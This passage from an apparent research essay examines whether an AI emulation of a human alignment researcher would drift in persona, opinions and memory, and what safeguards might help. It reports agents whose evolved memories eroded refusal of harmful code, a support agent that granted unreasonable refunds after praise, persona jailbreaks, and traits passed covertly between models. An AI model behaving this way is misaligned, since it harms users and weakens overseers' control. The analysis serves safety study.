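The evidence that particular models drift is stronger than the evidence for how much they drift. The main judge put Claude Sonnet 5's average gap over the 57 sessions at 0.165, but the averages from five different judges ranged from −0.116 to +0.166, and their consensus was only 0.037. The judges agreed more on which models drifted most. Newer models are not always steadier. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest of any model, while GPT-6's was near zero.

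A more important gap for this question is that a Claude model wrote the agent's side of the session in the 23-model comparison, so most of the models were reading another model's work. An emulation would be reading its own, and it remains untested whether each model would drift as far on its own work.

Direct questions about identity would be a poor way to catch such changes. The models' answers to questions like "Who are you?" still scored near the top of the scale even when their manner and stated preferences shifted. Leins and colleagues describe similar results from earlier studies of simulated people, in which models kept to their personas when asked about them directly but showed less and less of them in free conversation. R's emulation might still describe her scepticism perfectly after it had stopped being sceptical in its drafts.

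### Which subjects move a model

Whether alignment research is a risky subject for an emulation depends on which kinds of conversation shift a model's persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis* using activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. Subtracting the average over all the roles from the average for the default assistant gave a direction in activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default persona.

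The team then ran conversations of up to 15 turns in four areas, with another AI model playing the user. The models drifted only slightly and stayed within their usual range when helping with coding and writing. They moved well outside it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. These conversations had no system message, so fading attention to a persona description cannot have caused the drift.

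The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and edits kept a model near its default. It moved away when users made emotional disclosures, demanded that it reflect on its own processes, or asked it to write in a particular author's voice.

Alignment research contains both kinds of material. In one afternoon, R's emulation might fix a statistical script and then discuss whether a model like the one it runs on could be hiding its goals. The second task is closer to the conversations that caused drift. But in many of those conversations a user pressed the model about its own awareness. A technical paper about deception in other models may affect the persona more as an ordinary technical question would, though none of these studies tested this.

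Lu and colleagues measured activations while a model was helping with code, and found that coding kept models in range. Ding and colleagues interrupted coding sessions with a question, looked at what the model said about itself, and found that the sessions had shifted it. Both findings could be true, because a model could write code much as it always does and still answer a personal question differently afterwards.

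An ordinary assistant that drifts from its default persona is more likely to behave harmfully, whereas an emulation fails if it drifts back to the default. Lu and colleagues instructed a model, Qwen 3 32B, to play an information broker who helped with insider trading, and at first it complied with unethical requests. After the user had asked for several ordinary explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs. The return to the default was welcome in this case, but the same drift could weaken R's persona during a week of routine technical work.

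R's emulation might turn into a competent researcher with no particular character while hardly moving along the axis. "Researcher" is one of the roles that lie close to the assistant, and models usually took on such roles while still describing themselves as AI systems. Developers could use the axis to detect that an emulation had become theatrical or strange, but it would be much less sensitive to the loss of what distinguishes R from her colleagues.

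### Copies that talk to one another

Copies of R's emulation might review one another's work, in which case much of what each copy reads would come from the same underlying model. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between two copies of one model and some between different models. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, so that replies with similar meanings have similar numbers.

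When copies of one model debated each other, their replies began in a region shared by all the models and ended in a region typical of that model. Ko and Geiping call the final regions attractor-like, by analogy with the states that a physical system settles into. They support the claim with a separation score, which divides the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The formula guarantees the scores above one that they report for every model, because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centres. Better evidence comes from debates repeated with new random seeds, which returned to comparable regions, and from debates in which neither copy had a side to argue, where the models still separated.

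Different models pulled on each other unequally. If *s*_A and *s*_B are the endpoints that models A and B reach when each debates itself, and *m* is A's endpoint when it debates B, the pull on A is

α = (*m* − *s*_A) · (*s*_B − *s*_A) / |*s*_B − *s*_A|².

A value of 0 means A made no progress towards B's usual endpoint, and 1 means it moved as far as B's endpoint along the line between them. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began doing so too. Several other models made their partners more flattering.

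Ko and Geiping also describe a more extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025. In more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and ended by exchanging symbols and very few words.

None of these models was imitating an individual, and 20 turns is short. Still, the results suggest how all the copies of R might drift in the same direction and so fail to notice it in one another, because each could settle into the habits of its underlying model. Reviewers built on a different model would at least have different habits, although they might pass some of them on to the copies.

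### Reminders, internal limits and training

The simplest remedy is to remind the model who it is supposed to be. Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models filled in a clinical questionnaire about the student's visible symptoms, whose total score ranges from 0 to 54.

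Without any reminder, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Some of that fall may reflect changes of subject, since the judges saw only the latest four turns. Some reminders slowed the fall much more than others.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder at fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
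| Two-sentence reminder when the score had shifted | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona description at fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona description when the score had shifted | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instruction about particular behaviours when the score had shifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Reminding the model of its persona only when it showed signs of drift had no clear overall advantage over reminding it on a fixed schedule. The scheduled reminders seemed to wear off quickly. Scores held roughly steady over intervals that contained a reminder and fell by about five points over intervals without one, although the intervals without one included the steep fall at the start. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, so the effect of a permanent one might last longer.

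The most successful method used a separate model to compare the student's current ratings with the earlier ones, item by item, and to write an instruction about whatever had changed. Those ratings came from the same questionnaire that was later used to measure the method's success. A similar monitor for R's emulation might restore only the habits on its checklist.

The reminder that Ding and colleagues tested has a related weakness because it partly told the model how to answer several of the test questions. It consisted of two short exchanges, about 78 tokens in all, inserted once between the session and the question. The first told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and several of the questions asked about preferences. The second demonstrated a terse answer format. In a comparison on ten sessions, the reminder raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91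 out of 3.

Placebo reminders with the same structure but irrelevant content, such as a request to convert kilometres to metres, also raised the score, to between 1.90 and 2.16. Part of the benefit therefore came from any short, orderly interruption, and the rest depended on what the reminder said. On a separate test of strict output formats, the placebo worked about as well as the real reminder. The models passed 89.4% of the time with the placebo, 90.2% with the reminder and 82.1% with neither. A laboratory that reminded its emulation of R's scepticism would need a placebo for comparison. It would also need to test the scepticism on flawed research, because an emulation can repeat a description of R without exercising her judgement.

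Developers with access to a model's internals have another option. Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping, which prevents a model from moving too far from the assistant's end of the axis. At chosen layers of the network it replaces the activation *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0),

where *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the model is at 7, the minimum is −3 and the correction moves it up to 10. If the model is at 12, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful responses to prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safeguards by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. It also improved the model's behaviour in replays of several troubling conversations.

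Capping would push R's emulation towards the assistant, which is the wrong direction if the problem is reversion. Developers would instead have to find a direction that separated R from both the default persona and other researchers. Even then, restoring the activations might not restore the behaviour. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back along the Assistant Axis after a long session, its activations recovered but the judge's score for its answers fell by 0.24. This result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out steering in general, because they tested only one model at one layer.

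Models can also be trained to stay consistent. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for keeping to a persona over a whole conversation, and Leins and colleagues report that this reduced inconsistency by over 55%. Using this method requires being able to retrain the model. It also adds a reward to training that had been based on imitation, so the emulation would need a separate safety argument. An emulation rewarded for seeming consistent might learn to avoid the changes of mind that R would have had.

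### A stable persona can be the wrong one

Most of these measurements compare a model with itself at an earlier point or under other conditions, and a model can match its earlier self and still be a poor likeness of the person it emulates. Leins and colleagues used each simulated student's first ratings, rather than a real student's, as the target for later corrections. If a model exaggerated the symptoms in its first four turns, the monitor's corrections would have pushed it to keep exaggerating them.

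The same thing could happen to R. Suppose again that she tries to break her own argument on 80% of her pages, and that her emulation does so on 60% of its pages on the first day. With regular reminders, it stays at 60% all year, so it has not drifted, but it is 20 percentage points below R throughout. A second emulation also starts at 60% but rises to 75% as it works through more of her papers. A monitor that uses the first day as its standard would approve the first emulation and try to push the second back down.

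Developers could instead set the target from R's own pages, including some they had held back when building the emulation. The monitor could otherwise work the same way, and it would then correct errors present from the first day as well as those that appeared later.

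## How reading and work change its opinions, and how notes carry them on

R's emulation could keep her tone and working habits for months and still come to disagree with her about which research is worth doing. It constantly reads papers that argue for a position, and reading can change a model's opinions.

### Opinions before and after a task

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model a question, gave it a task, and then asked the question again with the task still in its context. They measured stated belief, the side a model takes when asked directly, and behaviour, the option it picks in a task where each option implies a side. For example, saying that it supports veganism would be a stated belief, and booking a vegan restaurant would be behaviour.

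The team compared four activities. In debates, two models argued opposite sides. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's opinion with a set technique, such as offering information or appealing to empathy. For in-depth reading, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing that the team placed in its context. For research, the model searched the web itself and wrote a report.

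Arguing with another model had the largest effect. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after debates and 72.7% after persuasion with information, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9% and 27.2%. These figures are for moral dilemmas and safety questions, so they can't be compared directly with the results for reading and research, which came from 51 survey questions about politics.

| Model | Stated beliefs changed after reading | Stated beliefs changed after research | Behaviour changed after reading | Behaviour changed after research |
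|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| Average | 15.2% | 8.0% | 16.9% | 15.3% |

On average, research changed about half as many stated beliefs as reading did, but it changed behaviour almost as much. An emulation could therefore finish a literature search, report the same views as before, and still choose different experiments. In the debates, GPT-5's stated beliefs changed more than its behaviour (54.7% against 40.6%), while Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour changed more than its stated beliefs (40.0% against 24.9%). During persuasion, stated beliefs changed in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation grew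 longer. A laboratory that only interviewed its emulation would miss some of these changes in behaviour.

Geng and colleagues suggest that doing research moved stated beliefs less than reading did because research agents keep little of what they find. The agents save only short excerpts and summaries, partly for copyright reasons, whereas the reading task put long documents into the context. The more conservative writing the models read, the further their beliefs generally shifted. With progressive writing, the shift came early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive.

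Another of their tests complicates this explanation. They removed the sentences most related to each survey question from a few texts, to see whether the shift would disappear. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and still changed 90% when the 200 most relevant sentences were missing. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing matters more than its particular facts. However, the 50 most relevant sentences on their own also changed 90% of the answers, so short excerpts can sometimes be enough. Each figure rests on only about 30 answers. It may also matter that a research agent writes its report in its own neutral prose, which is probably less persuasive than a book by a committed advocate.

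The low figures for research offer little reassurance about R's emulation. They measure how ordinary assistants' political opinions shifted after one task, and Geng and colleagues did not measure whether the shifts lasted. A model may also hold its trained views on gun control more firmly than an imitated view about how large an experiment needs to be. The emulation would do research for months, starting each search from the conclusions of earlier ones.

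Some of these shifts may have been reasonable responses to evidence. *BeliefShift* (2026), a benchmark for opinion change in language models, includes tests of whether a model can distinguish evidence-based revision from drift under conversational pressure. The percentages from Geng and colleagues count both kinds of change together. Whether a changed opinion is legitimate also depends on what R herself would have done.

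### Opinions that come from the work itself

Work can change a model's stated opinions even when the work contains no argument for the new opinions. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, an essay from 2026, describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each played "Worker C", one of four workers who summarised technical documents. Across 3,680 sessions, the experimenters varied the work, the pay, the manager's manner and the threat of replacement. The manager quickly accepted the summaries of half the agents, but made the others revise five or six times by repeatedly rejecting adequate work without explaining why.

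The agents then answered a survey of political attitudes. Those that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system, by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 of a point on a seven-point scale. The effect was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.6 standard deviations. Pay and how the manager treated them made no large difference.

In a smaller follow-up, agents wrote a note of two or three paragraphs for a future instance of themselves that would work in a different setting. New agents then read these notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, those with a note from a predecessor who had done repetitive work also showed the change in attitude, although their own work had been pleasant. Almost all the notes described what the work had been like, but they rarely mentioned politics, so a filter that removed political opinions would have let most of them through.

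The essay calls the follow-up preliminary. It also reports that some agents' writing showed they knew they were in a study, and suggests that the models may have been playing the sort of person who does such work. R's emulation already has a character to play, which might protect it. But research involves a lot of repetition and unexplained failure, and the emulation would leave itself notes about this every evening.

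### From a failed experiment to a settled belief

The emulation's notes affect its later work through a cycle. It writes something down, summarises it, stores the summary, retrieves it for a new task and reloads it into the context window. A finding can change at each step without anyone lying.

Suppose that on Monday R's emulation tries approach A and writes: "Approach A failed on two small models at the default learning rate. Larger models not tested." The learning rate controls how much each training step changes a model. On Friday, a summary of the week reduces the entry to "Approach A failed in our tests." At the end of the month, another summary reduces that to "Approach A does not work." This version goes into the notes that every later session can search.

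Qualifications are easy to cut from a summary because the sentence still makes sense without them. If each round of summarizing keeps a qualification 80% of the time, the qualification has a 64% chance of surviving two rounds and about an 11% chance of surviving ten. R might forget the learning rate too, but she would probably remember that she had given the idea only one afternoon.

In March the emulation plans a new project. A typical memory system returns the few stored notes closest in meaning to the plan. The emulation already thinks approach A is a dead end, so it searches for "alternatives to approach A", and the closest matches are notes about why it gave up on A. It reloads them, picks approach B, and records that it did so because A does not work, which adds another note with the same conclusion to the store.

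Repetition makes the original entry harder to find. If the system returns four notes, and nine later notes match the search as well as Monday's entry does, that entry has a 40% chance of appearing. With 39 later notes, its chance is 10%. The emulation has also stopped testing approach A, so no new result can contradict the belief.

### What repeated summaries do to correct information

*Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) tested two systems that rewrite each session into memory entries, and found that they produced fewer and less informative entries as sessions grew longer and denser. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls the gradual loss of information through repeated compression "summarization drift" and gives the example of a 350-turn history compressed at least three times in a week. Summaries can also exaggerate. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives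 an invented example in which repeated rewriting turns a mild preference into a strong one.

The clearest measurements are in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The team used 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 without any notes. The team then showed it correct solutions one at a time and had it update its written lessons after each. By the tenth pass through the puzzles, GPT-5.4 solved only 52.6% of them with its lessons in the context. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

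The solutions were correct, so the lessons must have caused the failures. Zhang and colleagues found that some lessons merged different kinds of puzzle, some fitted only the examples already seen, and some had lost the conditions under which they applied. This last fault is the closest parallel to what happened to approach A.

To find out which part of the process caused the damage, the team gave GPT-5.4 the same material in the same order and varied only the information and actions available to it when it updated its notes.

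| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw material and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

In these figures, banning rewriting added only 6.8 points, and hiding the earlier notes as well added another 20. This suggests that much of the harm came from writing new lessons under the influence of old ones, though Zhang and colleagues call rewriting the most damaging single step. If so, R's emulation should write up each experiment before reading earlier notes about it.

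Stronger models had the same problem. When four recent models had full control of their own notes, all of them improved at first and later declined. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, which was still better than having no notes.

### Copying remembered work

An accurate memory can also have too much influence. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that stored past tasks with their answers and retrieved the most similar ones as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a remembered one, the more closely the new answer tended to resemble the old one. This effect, which they call experience-following, helps when the old answer was right but spreads mistakes when it was wrong.

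An agent that predicted a car's path succeeded 40.5% of the time with a fixed memory of correct examples, but only 32.5% of the time when it stored everything it did. To check whether stored errors were responsible, Xiong and colleagues replaced the remembered answers with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened as the agent kept storing everything.

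Selecting what to store made a large difference. The driving agent reached 50.9% when it kept only answers that passed a strict check against the known solution. When a language model judged the answers instead, the agent reached 37.0%, which was better than keeping everything but worse than using a fixed memory. On a medical records task, however, the agent reached 31.4% with the model judge and 16.9% with the fixed memory. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The larger difficulty for an emulated researcher is that open research has no known solution to check against, so the emulation, or a model much like it, would often be the judge.

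Memory can change an agent's conduct as well as its accuracy. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on fixing ordinary software for three rounds and summarise strategies from its attempts. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

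In another experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service. The agent behaved safely until about round 60, then suddenly got worse. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. R's emulation could go wrong in the same way if a reviewer praised a paper with weak controls. Monitoring designed for gradual drift might miss a change that followed from one event.

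Even true facts about a person can do harm if they influence the wrong decisions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents stored notes about a user's personality, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then set them tasks where those traits should not have mattered. The notes still affected the settings the agents chose for software tools. Across eight models, the agents chose worse settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral notes. R may well be impatient in meetings, and an emulation that remembered this might stop her experiments too early.

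### When the emulation's conduct rewrites the profile of the original

In the cases so far, the emulation's notes change its beliefs about its subject matter, but notes can change its beliefs about R too. *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual town where "digital twins" of real people make friends and do jobs. The system infers a profile with 22 dimensions from a person's conversations and uses it to run the twin. Lin and colleagues describe inference and simulation as a loop, in which simulated interactions supply new evidence about behaviour that updates the profile. They expect this to make later simulation more faithful.

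The system's rule for updating a numerical trait shows what could go wrong. Each observation *x* comes with a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, which the system converts into a variance of 1 − *c*, with a minimum of 0.001. The new estimate is then a weighted average of the old estimate μ and the observation:

new μ = (μ/σ² + *x*/σ²_obs) / (1/σ² + 1/σ²_obs),

where σ² is the variance of the old estimate and σ²_obs is the variance of the observation.

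Suppose R's profile puts her scepticism at 0.80, with a variance of 0.04, and her emulation always displays three quarters of the scepticism in its profile. The first observation is therefore 0.60 and, with a confidence of 0.9, lowers the estimate to 0.74. The emulation then displays three quarters of 0.74, or 0.56, which lowers the estimate again. After ten updates, the profile puts R's scepticism at 0.55, although R has done nothing. The standard deviation has also fallen from 0.20 to 0.09, so the system treats the new estimate as more certain than the original.

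The rule would be reasonable if the ten observations came from R. When they come from her emulation, the system treats its own actions as evidence about the person it imitates, a mistake that Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. This would be hard to detect from inside the system, because the profile would move towards the emulation and the match between them would keep improving.

Lin and colleagues tested parts of the design. Every ten turns, the system rewrites a short description of the persona, adding new beliefs and commitments while keeping stable traits. Over 100 turns with eight fictional characters, a model judge rated fidelity at 4.48 out of 5 with the updated description and 3.61 with a fixed one. This is useful evidence that updating the description helps keep an assigned character from fading. But fidelity to a fictional character can be judged against its written description,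 and the test does not show whether a profile updated from a twin's conduct stays true to a living person.

### Safeguards that researchers have tested

The best-supported safeguard is to keep the original material. In the ARC-AGI experiments, agents that could choose between raw examples and written lessons mostly kept the examples, and they generally outperformed agents that had to turn everything into lessons. R's emulation could keep the data and Monday's entry about approach A, and consult both before repeating the conclusion. But after a year its own writing would be ten times as long as its context window, so it could not reread everything and would still depend on retrieval. Zhang and colleagues also accept that agents will eventually need some form of summary.

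Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested a compromise in which an agent stores its actions and their outcomes, writes new guidance from those records when a task needs it, and then discards the guidance. In four direct comparisons, discarding the guidance gave better results than saving it, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. Across nine combinations of model and task, the full method succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for an agent that only retrieved raw records and 49.0% for one that only retrieved saved lessons.

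Discarding the guidance does not remove all of its influence. Wang and colleagues describe "error reproduction", in which a mistaken rule shapes what an agent does, and a later summary of those actions produces the same rule again. Suppose the developers delete "Approach A does not work" from the emulation's notes. The logs would still contain six months of projects that avoided A, and the emulation could easily conclude that there was a good reason. The team found associations between earlier and later lessons that are consistent with error reproduction but do not prove it.

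Instructions to be careful help less. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its memories as references and make an independent decision, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Dabas and colleagues likewise found that neither prompt warnings nor relevance filters fully solved their problem. Whether deleting bad memories helps depends on how they are judged. In a network-security task, Xiong and colleagues raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% by deleting records that failed a strict check for helpfulness, but deletion guided by a language model lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1%.

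Less evidence supports attaching sources to conclusions. *AI YOU Town* links each summary to the conversation behind it and periodically repairs summaries that disagree with it. But its memory experiments removed whole layers of memory, so they do not show how much the links contributed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes keeping a permanent ledger of raw observations so that developers could measure how far the current memory has drifted from them.

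Even a perfect set of raw logs can correct an emulation's false beliefs about approach A but not those about R, because the emulation wrote the logs. To correct beliefs about her, developers would need to store R's own record separately, stop the emulation from editing it, and reserve part of each retrieval for her own pages. They could also allow only material from R herself to change her profile. None of these experiments tested that arrangement on a real person.

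## Fine-tuning on the emulation's own work

A stored note affects R's emulation only when a session retrieves it. Developers could also fine-tune the model on its own pages, which would let it use more of its past work without looking it up.

In a month of 20 working days, the emulation writes 400,000 words, or about 1,000 pages. A person or an automatic test selects 200 of those pages. Developers train the model on them, the updated model writes the next month's work, and the process repeats.

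### What each update can carry

The selected pages are used for training because they contain new findings. They also show R's manner, but only as often as the emulation reproduces it. If R tries to break her own argument on 80% of her pages and the emulation does so on 60%, the training data reflects the 60% rate. The pages also contain the underlying model's own habits, because that model wrote all of them.

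Selection also shifts the training data toward the selector's preferences. Suppose the selector prefers pages that reach a firm conclusion, and keeps 15% of the pages on which the emulation attacks its own argument but 27.5% of the others. Of the 200 selected pages, 90 contain such an attack, so the share has dropped from 60% to 45% before any training.

Under the martingale property that Falck and colleagues tested, a model's predictions should not shift on average when it learns from its own samples, provided there is no selection or new information from outside. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) uses this property to define forgetting as any change in a model's predictions from training on data it generated itself. The definition suits the emulation's essays better than its experiments, because a report of a real measurement contains information the model did not have. On pages without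 such information, a lasting change can come only from chance, imperfect training or the selector.

R would be the best selector, but reading 1,000 pages a month would leave her little time for anything else. Automatic scoring could select pages, but only for problems that can be scored that way. The emulation could also choose its own best pages, but *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a survey of self-improvement, reports that models routinely fail to correct themselves even when told where the error is, and that flawed reflection can reinforce a wrong belief. An emulation that had lost some of R's scepticism would probably also choose its training pages less sceptically.

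### How variety shrinks

Training on generated text can narrow a model even when nobody selects which text to use. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In their account, a model first loses the rare cases in the original data and later produces output that barely resembles it. They name three causes: each round draws only a finite sample, which is enough by itself to cause collapse; the model may be unable to represent the data exactly; and training is imperfect.

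Suppose that R's research ideas have boldness scores that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 (a variance of 100). In each round, the model produces 100 ideas. Developers then fit a new normal distribution to these 100 scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the scores most probable. The scores of the next 100 ideas come from this new distribution.

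The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their own mean. Scores always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is too low by an average factor of 1 − 1/100. After *k* rounds,

expected variance = 100 × 0.99^*k*,

which is about 61 after 50 rounds and 37 after 100. If the mean stayed at 50, ideas that score above 70 would fall from one in 44 to about one in 200 after 50 rounds, and one in 2,100 after 100.

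Each round also moves the mean by a random amount, and its expected squared distance from 50 after *k* rounds is 100 × (1 − 0.99^*k*). That is about 63 after 100 rounds, which corresponds to a typical distance of 8 points. This squared distance and the expected variance within a run always add up to 100, so the variance lost within runs becomes variance between them. Ten separately trained copies of R might therefore disagree with one another as much as R's own ideas once varied, while each copy's ideas varied much less than hers did.

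Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the average variance, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The average holds up because the variance grows in a few runs while it shrinks in the rest. The distance from the original distribution also grows without limit. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the wandering mean causes this, not the loss of variance.

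In this model, narrowing is slow when samples are large, so with 10,000 ideas a round, 99% of the variance would remain after 100 rounds. Selection can narrow the ideas much faster. Keeping the bolder half leaves 36% of the variance after one round, about as much as 100 rounds of refitting left in the earlier example with smaller samples. A selector whose preferences correlate only weakly with boldness (0.3) would leave 94% after one round and, if the correlation held, 49% after 12. It would also raise mean boldness by 2.4 points in the first round.

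### The loss of rare ideas

The same process can remove an idea altogether, since a model that learns only from the latest pages cannot recover an idea that appears on none of them. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how quickly this happens. If an item appears λ times in the original data, and its count in each round follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events, then

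chance that it survives *k* rounds = 1 − exp(−λ*g*ₖ),

where *g*₁ = 1 and each later value is *g*ₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−*g*ₖ). The table applies the formula to ideas in R's record, assuming that each round produces as much text as the record contains.

| Times the idea appears in the record | Chance that it survives 12 rounds | Chance that it survives 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4% |
| 5 | 52% | 17% |
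| 20 | 95% | 54% |
| 50 | More than 99% | 85% |

In a month, R's emulation writes only a fifth as much as the record contains. If it is trained each month on that month's pages alone, an idea that R had written down five times would appear about once in the first month and have a 14% chance of lasting the year, as in the first row. Suresh and colleagues emphasise that common words are lost slowly, but those words appear far more often than a researcher's most valuable ideas, which she may have written down only twice.

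A language model doesn't store ideas as counts, and it can produce an idea that its latest training data left out. These odds would apply most closely to a model that learned everything from the latest round. Fine-tuning changes a model less than that, so the odds are more useful for comparing common and rare ideas than for forecasting.

### What changed when researchers kept the original data

Shumailov and colleagues also tested the loop on a language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every passage, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. Later models produced more of the text that the first model was likely to produce, along with some passages it would never have written. By the fifth round, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a remark about translation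 into more than 100 languages.

The damage was limited, however. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the error on real text in an earlier version of this experiment rose, fell back and settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's level. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10% of the original data into every round, performance declined only slightly. Their method of generating text may also have exaggerated the narrowing, because it searched for likely continuations instead of sampling.

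In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the assumption that each round's output replaces the earlier data. They trained a series of small language models from scratch on children's stories. The error on real stories kept rising when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the originals and all the earlier generated ones.

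They also proved a result for a simple linear model that helps explain the difference. If new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of error, so 12 rounds add 12 units. If the data accumulate, round *i* adds only 1/*i*² units, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never passes 1.65. If the pile of data grows but is purely generated, round *i* adds 1/*i* units, and the total reaches 3.1 after 12 rounds and grows without limit.

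Later work suggests that the worst predicted outcomes are avoidable. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers and concluded that the most alarming scenarios depend on developers discarding their real data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports that a modified training loss also reduced collapse in the more recent models Llama 3 and Gemma 3.

Rare material is still at risk. In an experiment on pictures of faces, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models trained on accumulated data preserved major differences, such as gender, but apparently stopped generating glasses and accessories. The error also rose slowly, unlike in the language experiments. R's emulation could similarly keep the main themes of her work for years but lose the unusual questions that made her worth imitating, and its average error would hardly change.

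### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Research on subliminal learning gives a reason to doubt that developers could protect the emulation just by reading the selected pages and removing anything unlike R. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A "teacher" model was told to love cats and then continued lists of random numbers. A filter removed everything except correctly formatted numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists, without the instruction, sometimes began to name the cat as its favourite animal.

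Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem for teachers and students that start from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let θ be the student's weights and θ + δ the teacher's, where δ is a small difference. On any input, the two outputs differ by about Jδ, where J describes how the output responds to a small change in each weight. One small training step of size η, with squared error as the loss, changes the student's weights by

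η JᵀJδ.

The component of this change towards the teacher is proportional to δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|². This is never negative, so the step cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. The argument requires δ to be small, so it would fail if the two models started from unrelated weights.

When the teacher and student are the same emulation, they share the same weights, so δ is zero and the weights contain no difference to pass on. A difference can still come from the context. The cat-loving teacher had an instruction that its student lacked, and an emulation at the end of a long session has a history that a fresh copy lacks. Ding and colleagues found that working sessions shifted how models presented themselves. If a month of debugging had made R's emulation curt, training later copies on its output might make them curt from the start, even if developers had selected only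 tables of results for the training data.

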